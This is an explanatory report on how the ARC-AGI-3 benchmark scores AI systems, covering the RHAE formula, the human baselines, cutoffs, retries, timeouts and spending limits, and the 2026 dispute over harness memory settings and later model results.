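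The ARC Prize Foundation scores each level separately because levels differ so much in length. The sixth level of vc33 takes people about 50 actions, while the first takes fewer than five. If the foundation added up actions across the whole game, five wasted moves on the sixth level would outweigh anything a player did on the first. The foundation also gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes get through the early ones by chance.

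The 1.15 maximum stops one lucky level from dominating a game's score. If people need 20 actions and an AI finds a two-action shortcut, the squared ratio is 100. *OPINE-World* (2026) reproduces the official formula, which applies the maximum after squaring. An AI therefore reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and gains nothing by using fewer than that.

### The human baseline and its revision

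At launch, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest number of actions among the people who tried the game. The foundation wanted a strong standard that didn't depend on a single exceptional player.

ARC Prize changed this on 14 April 2026, three weeks after the launch. It had found at least one level on which an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution, and it called this the "luck factor". With a baseline close to the best possible play, one unlucky choice could decide the score for the level. People who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could also end up below 100%, because the maximum for a level was then 1.0 and better play on other levels could not make up for one poor score.

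ARC Prize now sets the baseline at the upper median number of actions among people who completed the level. This is the middle value, or the higher of the middle two if an even number of people completed it. The maximum level score rose from 1.0 to 1.15 at the same time.

If six people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 24, 30 and 45 actions, the second-best count is 15 and the upper median is 24.

| Player | Level score under the launch rule | Level score since 14 April |
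|---|---|---|
| AI that uses 30 actions | 25% | 64% |
| AI that uses 20 actions | 56% | 115% |
| Person who used 24 actions | 39% | 100% |

ARC Prize put the overall effect of the new rule at half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is plausible for the models of the time, which finished almost no levels, but surprisingly small for people, since the rule should raise the score of anyone who finished a level at an ordinary pace.

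One reason may be that the two rules often give the same number on the hardest levels. If only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is the second-best result. In the plays that ARC Prize published, only two or three people finished the last level of five of the 25 public games (bp35, sp80, g50t, ka59 and su15). Two people completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline would be the slower person's result. The standard is therefore still strict on the levels that carry the most weight, because people who fail a level are left out of the calculation.

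ARC Prize also replaced 15 of the 25 public games with new versions on the same day. *Workspace Optimization* (2026), a paper on an agent called DreamTeam, added up the published baselines for those games and found that the total had risen by 11.3%, from 9,215 actions to 10,253. The paper treats a higher baseline as a sign of a harder game, since people needed more moves, but it also gives an AI more moves to work with. Public scores from before and after 14 April are not strictly comparable, because the baseline, the maximum and the games all changed at once.

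In the 20 April version of the foundation's paper, the chapter on scoring still defines the baseline as the second-best human, but the chapter on human testing gives the upper median.

### What a typical person scores

The launch headline compared 100% for people with 0.26% for AI. The human figure means only that people can beat every game, while the AI figure is an RHAE score. The Decoder warned at the time that people and machines "aren't measured on the same scale".

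A typical human player scores below 100% on the scale used for AI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. OpenAI doesn't explain its calculation, and it had an interest in a low figure, which makes its own models look better by comparison.

The published plays make an average score of about 48% over all 25 games plausible, though they cover only five games, too few to confirm it. For each of the five, ARC Prize lists how many levels each of ten players completed. In ft09, four players finished all six levels, and the others finished 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. If all ten had matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 46%. The same calculation gives 44% for ka59, 71% for vc33, 74% for ar25 and 100% for r11l,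 for an average of 67% over the five games. Actual scores must be lower, since many players needed more actions than the baseline.

The commentator momom2, working independently of OpenAI, read the foundation's charts with help from an AI model and estimated that the average person scores between 40% and 80% (*momom2's shortform*).

Nobody outside the foundation can work out how scores vary from person to person over the whole public set, because the files don't identify players across games. *Tycho* (2026), the paper on the system that scored 100% on the public games, reports this limitation and compares its agent with human players one game at a time, using 340 of the 342 recordings.

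ARC Prize has always explained what its 100% means, but the headline made it easy to assume that an ordinary person gets a perfect score. On the public games in mid-2026, the average tester scored 48% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33%, which is the fairer comparison.

### The case for and against squaring

Critics also objected that squaring hides how much of a game an AI completed. In the five-level game, an AI that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. Many people would say the first AI did better, because it worked out the whole game.

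The ARC Prize Foundation adapted its formula from a robot-navigation measure that rewards a robot for reaching its goal and taking a short route. It squared the ratio because it considered half credit too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as people. Squaring also cuts the score of a system that needs ten times as many actions from 10% to 1%. This heavier penalty makes sense as a defence against search agents like those that won the preview.

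momom2 argues that the formula punishes below-human play "quadratically for no reason", and that the maximum prevents it from measuring play above the human level. Together, in momom2's view, these make the score close to a yes-or-no test of whether an AI matches the best human. That overstates it. The baseline is the median finisher, not the best, and an AI that needs 1.5 times the baseline still gets 44% for the level.

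momom2 also describes the contrast between the human and AI figures as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation picked its statistics to get a striking result. The foundation had published the outline of its method in August 2025, seven months before the launch, but that outline mentioned neither the square nor the level weights.

Squaring the ratio and weighting levels unequally can't explain the gap at launch. Models scored near zero because they completed almost no levels. They could take at most five times the baseline number of actions, so any level they completed scored at least 0.04, or at least 0.2 without the square. Removing the square would therefore have raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.26% to at most 1.3%. Weighting all levels equally as well could have raised it to about 7%, assuming that no hidden game has more than ten levels, the most in any public game.

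The square has also mattered less than ARC Prize expected as models improved. The foundation had predicted that AI would still need many more actions than people, even on games it could beat. It found instead that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. For such models, differences in score come mostly from how many levels they finish.

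The simplest remedy would be to publish the number of levels completed next to every score, as ARC Prize did for the preview. An RHAE score of 25% would then be much easier to interpret.

### What one number leaves out

The score alone doesn't show whether an agent lost points by using too many actions or by leaving levels unfinished. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes an agent that cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and, on the typical cleared level, used 77% as many actions as the human baseline. It still scored only 59.4% because it left 40 levels unfinished. Players have to complete levels in order, so the unfinished ones are always the last in their game and carry the most weight.

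Systems that reach the maximum score can still differ in how many actions they use. VISTA, a harness that lets a model look back at stored images of the game, scored 100.00 on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *VISTA* that it used 7,302 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines combined. A system that used twice as many actions as VISTA could also have scored 100, so they publish the total number of actions alongside the score.

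VISTA's prompt included an instruction to use as few actions as possible. The human testers received no such instruction, and they earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they made. People who knew that every move counted would probably have used fewer. ARC Prize's own prompt doesn't mention scoring either, so its official runs are closer to the conditions the testers faced.

An AI can score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level, a possibility that ARC Prize's explanation of the score does not account for. In the five-level example, an AI that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can take 59 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 50, and still score 100%.

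The action count also combines the moves a player needs to learn a level with the moves needed to carry out the solution. Suppose people typically explore for 10 moves on each of two levels, then need 40 more moves to solve one and 5 more to solve the other, so the baselines are 50 and 15. An AI that explores for 20 moves on each level and then plays perfectly scores 69% on the long level and 36% on the short one, although it was equally slow to learn both. The foundation has estimates of the shortest solution to each level, which could help separate the two kinds of moves, but the official score doesn't use them. *Witness* reports a second score that compares the AI with the shortest solution.

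The score doesn't include computation, time or money. The foundation calls it an "opinionated decision" to fold them into the number of actions. For people this is fairly reasonable, because someone who needs few moves usually hasn't spent hours on a game. The median attempt in the human tests lasted 7.4 minutes. A model, by contrast, can reason at length before every move.

Costs on ARC Prize's community leaderboard, which are mostly self-reported, vary widely even among systems with almost the same score. An agent listed as baseline1 scored 99.0% on the public games for $400, Retrodict scored 99.9% for $654, and Tycho scored 100% for $2,986. DreamTeam cost $18,000 and scored 38.1%, though it used older models. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses, or roughly $320 for 25 games. The foundation publishes the cost next to the score, which is better than including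 it in the scoring formula because prices change, while the number of moves in a recorded game stays the same.

RHAE also has no term for priors, which count against a system in Chollet's 2019 formula, so a company could raise a model's score by training it on thousands of similar games.

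## Attempts, retries, timeouts and spending limits: what ends a run and what it costs

A puzzle or game can end without an answer because a request fails, time runs out or the budget is used up. The rules for these cases can change a score by tens of points. People also use "trying again" to mean three different things.

| What the system repeats | Term | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a puzzle | Attempt | Two allowed per test input, and one correct answer is enough |
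| A request that failed | Retry | None, because no answer or move reached the test |
| A level of a game | Reset | Counts as an action, on top of the moves already made |

### Two answers per puzzle

Chollet's 2019 rules allowed three answers per test input, and ARC Prize cut this to two for its 2024 competition. A correct answer on the last attempt counts as much as one on the first, so more attempts mean higher scores. For example, if a model has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, independent of the others, its chance of getting at least one right is 1 − 0.6², or 64%, with two attempts and 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%, with three.

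Real systems gain much less from an extra attempt than they would if their answers were unrelated, because those answers tend to share the same mistakes. Greenblatt's 2024 system scored 48% on public puzzles with two attempts and 50% with three. If its answers had been unrelated and the puzzles equally hard, it would have scored about 62% with three. The 2020 contest scores, which allowed three answers, are therefore probably only slightly inflated compared with later ones, though this estimate is based on one system.

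The limit on attempts applies only to answers that a system submits. In its expensive setting, OpenAI's o3 preview worked through each puzzle up to 1,024 times before submitting anything.

A newer test, *Continual-ARC* (2026), penalizes extra answers. The solver gets a budget of 16 for each puzzle input, and using feedback reduces that budget. When it submits a grid, it learns only whether the grid is right. A solver that uses 4 before succeeding has used 25% of its budget, and one that never succeeds loses all 16, however few attempts it made. Under ARC Prize's rules, a model gets the same score whether its first or second answer is right.

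### Resets and undo in the games

ARC-AGI-3 has no fixed number of tries. After a loss, a game accepts only a reset, according to *Actions*, a page in ARC Prize's developer documentation. A reset restarts the current level, or the whole game if the player has not moved since the level began, so two resets in a row always restart the game. Some games also have an undo, which takes back the last move but counts as an action, so making and undoing a mistake uses two actions.

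ARC Prize blocks full restarts in competition mode, which the Kaggle contest uses. A system can open each game only once, and a request to restart the game restarts only the current level. Without these limits, a system could learn a game in one play and win it in very few moves in a second, so its score would measure how well it repeats a solution. Games it never opens still count towards its average.

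In ARC-AGI-3, failed attempts count against a player only through the actions they use. *VRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control computers, instead counts complete trials, each running from a reset to success, failure or the interaction limit, and reports the share of tasks an agent solves within a set number of trials. An agent that fails five times, after ten actions each time, has used five trials in VRL-Bench. In ARC-AGI-3, it has used about as many actions as an agent that took 50 in a single attempt.

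Resetting often is usually a bad sign. In the public game dc22, Claude Opus 4.7 reset 17 times in 295 actions without working out which object it controlled, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Human testers could reset a level at any time, and the ARC Prize Foundation reports that some did so after finding the solution, to finish more efficiently. That makes sense only if they thought the moves before the reset would not count. If the human baseline left out those moves but an AI's total included them, the comparison would favour people. The foundation describes its measure as the total number of actions on first contact, which suggests that it counted those moves for both people and AIs, but it doesn't address this case directly.

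It also counted a session as an attempt only if the person took more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost at once don't appear as failures. This probably raises the human success rate a little.

### The cutoff at five times the human baseline

A model that is lost can keep taking actions for as long as someone pays. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 490 actions on the fourth level of dc22 and went through five theories that contradicted each other. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that a full test of a strong reasoning model would cost tens of thousands of dollars, so it stops a model on any level once the model has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline. If the baseline is 30 actions, the model gets 150. The limit presumably includes resets, since they count as actions.

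The foundation calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible. That is true for the level on which a model is stopped, because a level that takes more than five times the baseline earns less than 4% of its value. But levels come in order, so the model also loses the chance to score on every later level. In a six-level game, a model that needs six times the baseline on level 2 but matches people on every other level would score about 91% without the cutoff. With the cutoff, it would get credit only for level 1 and score 4.8%.

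This case is extreme and probably rare, since strong models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. But being stuck isn't always final, as we can see from the restored plays in the study by Aioanei and colleagues.

Researchers who test their own systems on the public games can set looser limits. The agents in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* could take up to 1,500 actions on a level, ten times ARC Prize's limit for a level with a baseline of 30.

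### What happens when a request fails

In ARC Prize's harness, a model sends one move per reply, and each reply requires a new request to the provider. The human baselines for the public games average about 685 actions, so finishing a game in a similar number of actions takes hundreds of requests.

Suppose that 1% of requests fail at random and that a game takes 1,000 of them. If any failure ended the game, the chance of avoiding a cutoff would be 0.99^1000, or 0.004%. If the software instead retries each failed request up to three times, a request fails for good only when four attempts in a row fail. That happens once in 100 million cases, so the game avoids a cutoff about 99.999% of the time. Failed requests do much less damage in the puzzles, where each one loses a single answer to one puzzle, than in a game, where one can lose every remaining level.

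The software ARC Prize uses for the puzzles has separate settings for attempts and retries. According to ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), retries happen within a single attempt when a call to the provider fails. The README doesn't give the number of retries used for the published scores, which anyone trying to reproduce a score at a high reasoning setting would want to know.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, a model playing the games can name its move in plain text or in a structured format, and the software prompts it again if a structured reply is invalid. With an example agent in ARC Prize's documentation, however, one malformed reply ends the game. The documentation suggests that developers substitute a random legal move, which keeps the game going but uses up an action on a move the model didn't choose.

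Lencevicius (2026) notes in *When the harness decides success* that the published runs of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had no retry for connection failures. Lencevicius added one to a modified copy of the harness and ran the model on four public games. In these tests, a game also ended if the model sent four empty or unusable replies in a row.

### Why some failures repeat

Retries help much less when the question itself causes the failure than when the failure is random. A reasoning model takes longer on a hard puzzle, and if the connection closes after ten minutes while the model needs fifteen, a retry will probably time out too. If every request about a certain puzzle has a 90% chance of timing out, four in a row will all fail 66% of the time, which almost never happened with the random 1% failures above.

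In two of Lencevicius's set-ups, the software regularly asked the model to summarise the game so far and allowed 8,192 tokens for the reply, including the reasoning. At the high thinking level, the model sometimes used all the tokens on reasoning and returned an empty summary. Four requests in a row failed this way, and the game ended. One game finished normally when rerun with the same limit, but another failed the same way twice. Lencevicius then raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, and ARC Prize later removed the 8,192-token limit from its own harness because of the same problem.

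### When a retry becomes an extra answer

Retrying after a dropped connection gives the model no advantage, but retrying because of what the model replied can raise its score without making it any better at the puzzles. Suppose a model returns the right grid 40% of the time, a wrong grid 30% of the time and no usable grid the other 30%. If an unusable reply counts as wrong, the model scores 40% with one attempt. It scores 52% if the software retries once after an unusable reply, and 57% if the software keeps retrying until it gets a grid.

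GPT-4's replies were unusable about as often in the tests by Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, with grids missing or the wrong size. ARC Prize asks again after an invalid move in a game, which is probably harmless by comparison, since a badly formatted reply reveals little about whether the move was good.

Running a whole game again is riskier, because by then the score is known. Keeping the better of two results, as Zeng and colleagues did, can only raise the average. Lencevicius tried to prevent this by fixing the rules before the first paid run. A game got one re-run if it ended in an error, or if it hit the 12-hour time limit and the model's replies had taken more than twice as long as expected. The re-run's score counted even if it was worse.

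In the game ft09, the first run with the Standard harness scored 58.17 and the re-run scored 18.11. The results used the re-run, and the average for that set-up over the four games was 9.24. Using the first run instead would have raised the average to about 19.

Even so, Lencevicius changed the rules once after seeing results. The larger allowance for summaries came with a replacement run of ft09 in another set-up, which scored 18.06, compared with 71.43 for the run it replaced. Lencevicius reports both scores and admits that one of the study's main conclusions, about memory settings, depends on which score is used.

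### Puzzles that never got an answer

When the retries run out, the tester has to decide how to score a puzzle the model hasn't answered. Suppose 30 of 120 puzzles time out and the model solves 63 of the other 90. Counting the missing ones as wrong gives 52.5%, and leaving them out gives 70%. Leaving them out means assuming that the missing puzzles were as easy as the rest.

ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong on its leaderboard, or sometimes publishes no score if there are too many. The first large number of missing answers came in April 2025, when it tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. At the high setting, most of the puzzles timed out or came back without an answer. ARC Prize kept these runs off the leaderboard but published the partial figures, which are used to calculate the fourth column below. It had full results a few months later.

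| Model at high setting | Puzzles answered | Accuracy on those | Score if missing count as wrong | Later full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | About 30% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | About 26% | 58.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | About 1% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | About 2% | 6.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, one way of counting gave scores about 20 to 30 points too high and the other gave scores more than 30 points too low. ARC Prize had warned that the partial results were an upper bound. Early answers were right more often than late ones, wrong answers tended to use more tokens, and the puzzles that never returned an answer were ones that weaker settings also tended to fail. On ARC-AGI-2, too few puzzles returned answers for the partial scores to mean much. o3's 6% was close to the full result, but it rests on one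 solved puzzle.

The missing answers were partly due to how ARC Prize requested them. Its software sent each question as a single synchronous request, which holds the connection open until the complete answer is ready, and ARC Prize reported consistent timeouts at the higher reasoning settings. Providers also offered streaming, which sends the answer in pieces, and OpenAI had begun to offer a background mode for long jobs. Either option can affect whether an answer arrives without changing the model's ability to solve puzzles.

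ARC Prize doesn't state how many answers can be missing before it withholds a score. At the medium setting, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles in the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set. ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong and published 53%. Leaving them out would have given 57%. ARC Prize published no score for a run that returned only 37 answers.

ARC Prize promises to explain each omission. In June 2026, for example, it published ARC-AGI-2 scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the low, medium and high settings (62.22%, 71.67% and 72.08%) and said it had left out the maximum setting because of timeouts.

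Counting unanswered questions as wrong is fairer if the reader wants to know how well the service works, because for a customer no answer is in practice a wrong answer. A reader who wants to know what the model can do learns more from no score than from a misleading one. But a missing score also looks better for the provider than a low one, and only a fixed threshold for withholding scores would rule out suspicion of favouritism.

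### Time limits

Kaggle's time limit applies to the whole test and is 12 hours for ARC-AGI-2 and nine for ARC-AGI-3. If a system plays the 55 private ARC-AGI-3 games one after another, it has an average of just under ten minutes for each. That is close to the median of 8.1 minutes for successful human plays, but the system also has to run its language model on the same processor in that time.

ARC Prize's guide to running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on Kaggle describes the model as slow on the hardware there and advises contestants to use it only for the decisions that need it. The guide gives 50 actions per game as an example, less than a tenth of the average human baseline on the public games. It also advises a short time limit for each game, because a submission that runs too long fails entirely, including the games it has already finished.

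Time limits can also end runs by commercial models. Lencevicius used the benchmark's 12-hour limit, which ended two of the four counted runs with the Standard harness. In ft09 the model took a median of 176 seconds per reply, which leaves time for only about 245 moves. With the Provider Adapter harness, the median reply took between 9 and 32 seconds depending on the game, which leaves time for at least 1,350 moves.

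Lencevicius ran the set-ups on different days, so some of the difference in speed may have come from how busy Google's servers were. When a time limit ends a game, the result therefore depends on the provider's speed as well as the model's skill.

### One run per score

Because ARC Prize runs each test only once, every published score depends partly on luck. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the one that endless testing would give. For a model that solves half of 120 puzzles, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120), or about 4.6 points. At 95% it falls to 2 points, because results vary less when a model solves nearly every puzzle. The 0.4-point difference between Opus 4.8's medium and high settings on ARC-AGI-2 is far smaller than either standard error.

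The 4.6 points measure how well a score predicts results on fresh puzzles of the same kind. If ARC Prize repeated the test on the same 120 puzzles, the scores would probably vary less. For example, a model that always solves the same 60 puzzles and fails the other 60 would score 50% every time.

Scores on individual games can vary more between runs. The two runs of ft09 with the same set-up scored 58.17 and 18.11. A 40-point difference in one game changes a 55-game average by only 0.7 points. If every game varied as much, the average would have a run-to-run error of roughly 4 points, though that estimate rests on a single pair of runs, both of which reached the time limit.

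Low scores are especially fragile. Opus 4.8 set a new record in June 2026 with 1.5%, less than a model would earn by playing one of the 55 games perfectly. One reply to ARC Prize's announcement asked what the margin of error was and whether anyone could tell which model was ahead. That was a fair question at the time, but it matters less now that the best models are tens of points ahead of the weaker ones.

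Averaging four runs would halve the error that comes from luck within a run, but it would quadruple the cost, to about $75,000 for GPT-6 Astra at its best setting.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run also applies to outside teams that ask for verification, and it includes what their systems spend on commercial models. ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 for each new verified high score.

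Opus 4.8 soon exceeded this limit, costing more than $10,000 on the 55 semi-private games, and ARC Prize announced that it would set a hard maximum per game from then on. An equal split of $10,000 would be about $182 per game. GPT-6 Astra later exceeded the limit by much more. The table gives ARC Prize's figures for the runs with the Standard harness, with the cost per game calculated from the total.

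| Reasoning effort | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | $475 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | $678 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | $740 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | $874 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | $694 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | $905 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the runs cost between $17,332 and $23,457.

The run without reasoning cost the most, and the run with the most reasoning cost the least. On puzzles, more reasoning usually costs more. But in a game, a model that reasons less probably makes more moves before it wins or reaches the cutoff, and each move is another request that includes the earlier notes. A spending limit would therefore have stopped the lower reasoning settings sooner.

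If ARC Prize had stopped the max-effort run at the $10,000 limit, it would have played 21 of the 55 games and reported a score of about 24% instead of 62.7%. This estimate assumes that it played the games one at a time, that the games cost and scored about the same on average, and that unplayed games counted as lost.

ARC Prize's own bill could have stayed below $10,000, because it calculates these costs at the provider's public prices and accepts free credits from the companies it tests. But the policy makes no exception for credits, and the limit still appears there alongside a link to the Astra results.

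High costs also make old scores harder to compare with new ones. In June 2026 ARC Prize changed its instructions for the games to tell models explicitly that they could carry notes forward, because GPT and Gemini models had been replying with only a move. It did not retest the six earlier models because it expected that to cost about $40,000. Their scores come from the old instructions, and it is unknown how much the new ones would have helped them.

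## July to December 2026: memory settings and the filling of ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, about five times the record Claude Opus 4.8 had set a month earlier. The score still looked oddly low for a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. On 29 July, OpenAI published its own experiment and blamed much of the low score on the harness.

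### Playing without a memory

A reasoning model works through a problem in private reasoning that customers don't see, then writes a short reply. ARC Prize's harness kept the replies, which contained the moves and any notes, but discarded the reasoning after every move. On its next turn, the model had a record of its earlier moves but not of the reasoning behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 screens, and fewer if moves set off animations. People need about 685 actions to finish an average public game. Halfway through such a game, the model could no longer see anything from the opening levels, where the player learns the basic rules. It also lost its early notes unless it had copied them into later replies.

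OpenAI ran the public games again through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to software developers, with two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. The model thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first level.

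The gain was therefore roughly threefold. *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software company Noqta, reports a fivefold gain, but it compares 38.3% on the public games with 7.8% on the hidden ones. The Decoder's headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol with these settings beats Claude Opus 5 has the same problem, because the verified 30.16% for Opus 5 came from the hidden games and the official harness.

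### What custom harnesses added

By late July, outside teams had gone much further on the public games. Many of their harnesses had the model write each game's rules as a program. According to the ARC Prize community leaderboard, one of them, Retrodict, requires the model to show that a proposed rule reproduces the recorded moves before making new ones. This check uses no actions. Once the program predicts the game correctly, the model can also test plans in it without acting in the real game.

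Zeng and colleagues built their harness, Schema, on the same idea. They tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol too, so there are three results for that model on the same 25 games.

| Harness | What the model has to work with | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | Its own notes and the latest screens | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's harness | Retained reasoning and a compacted history | 38.3% |
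| Schema | A program of each game's rules, tested against the record | 95.35% |

The reruns of low-scoring games inflate Schema's figure somewhat, but they can't account for most of the 57-point difference. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches the verified score on the hidden games, but the 100% is most likely for the public ones, because outsiders can't run the hidden games themselves.

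Memory and tools did not guarantee a high score. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% at a cost of $2,912.

### One interface for everyone, or each company's own

The ARC Prize Foundation had decided before the launch to test every model through one minimal interface. It wants the official leaderboard to show the public how general the models are, so it tries to discount gains from targeting the benchmark. A developer may study the public games and then test a system on them. To show how little such a score means, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves. A developer may also prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or by writing useful strategies into the harness. The foundation argues that the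 resulting score partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the system.

Its main evidence is the Duke University harness, with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the game tr87 and 0% on bp35. But the foundation also reports that the researchers had seen only ls20, ft09 and vc33 when they built their harnesses, so tr87 and bp35 were both new to them. The Duke harness therefore worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which supports only the weaker claim that a harness helps unevenly. The community leaderboard lists an agent of very similar design, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, at 50.2% on the public games.

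OpenAI argues that no test measures a model by itself, because even a minimal harness involves choices about the settings, the prompt and the treatment of old messages. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so the official harness tested a set-up that OpenAI advises customers not to use. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument, and its post ends by recommending the Responses API. The experiment is still good evidence, because both runs used the same model and games.

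ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older style of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it had, the harness affected companies' models differently even though its code was the same for all of them.

Chollet, as quoted by Noqta, rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them along with the cost. By that standard, Schema fails and OpenAI's two settings pass. The foundation had predicted in its launch paper that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside AI companies' own products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into o1.

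The human tests also support OpenAI's position. ARC Prize wants people and machines to face the same conditions, but human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, while a model in the official harness lost any reasoning it did not write down. A harness that preserves reasoning therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. A common interface is more useful for comparing companies with each other, though it puts models trained to rely on private reasoning at a greater disadvantage than models that write good notes.

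### GPT-6 Astra in September

In September 2026, ARC Prize settled the question of memory settings by reporting results from two harnesses. One of them, the Provider Adapter harness, preserves reasoning and compacts long histories, much as OpenAI's own harness had in July. ARC Prize says it uses one harness to compare models under the same conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it. It tested GPT-6 Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort.

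| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Cost with Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $23,457 |

The choice of reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the Provider Adapter. The lowest Provider Adapter score was 34 points above the highest Standard score.

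OpenAI's July post gives no separate scores for the two memory features, but the bottom row gives some evidence about which matters more. With the model set to no reasoning, the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really produces no private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how it handles the history of the game. This is an inference from single runs, and the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

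Oddly, the model did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning in the Standard harness. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at the low setting does some of its thinking in private, which the harness discards. ARC Prize does not explain the result, and luck may have played a part.

The adapter also saved time and money. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. This comparison covered the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, out of a possible 480 across the public and semi-private games. At the high setting, the adapter run cost about $342 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester.

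### Why less reasoning could cost more

With the Provider Adapter, as with the Standard harness, the run with the most reasoning was the cheapest. A model that reasons less probably needs more moves, and those extra moves could cost more than it saves on reasoning.

Suppose reading the game's history costs 20 cents per request at any setting, and thinking adds 30 cents at high effort and 5 cents at low effort. A high-effort model that finishes a level in 40 moves costs 40 × $0.50, or $20. A low-effort model costs half as much per move, but if it needs 120 moves for the same level, the total is 120 × $0.25, or $30.

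With the Standard harness, the low setting had by far the lowest score. It also cost about $10,000 less than medium, probably because a model that reaches the cutoff on an early level never plays the later ones.

### Fewer moves than people

At the max setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The official score doesn't fully reflect this margin because it is capped at 1.15. The baseline is the median of the people who finished a level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player, but not necessarily the best one.

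ARC Prize's replays also show that Astra kept track of games by writing notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In the game s5i5, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists, in order, changes to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers, 8 and 10. Another note in the same game lists the screen coordinates to click for each operation. In wa30, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything and which way it faces.

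Other models had written notes of this kind, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. It describes them as improvised algebra, short of a full programming language. Dense notes help most in the Standard harness, where the model can keep only what it writes down, but Astra still scored no higher than 62.7% there.

### Is ARC-AGI-3 saturated?

Later models repeated the pattern. The table adds the scores that Faisal reported in December to Astra's best results.

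| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not reported |

With the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 is saturated for the leading models. The three with scores are within 2.5 points of each other. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so two games could account for the whole gap between Argon and a perfect score.

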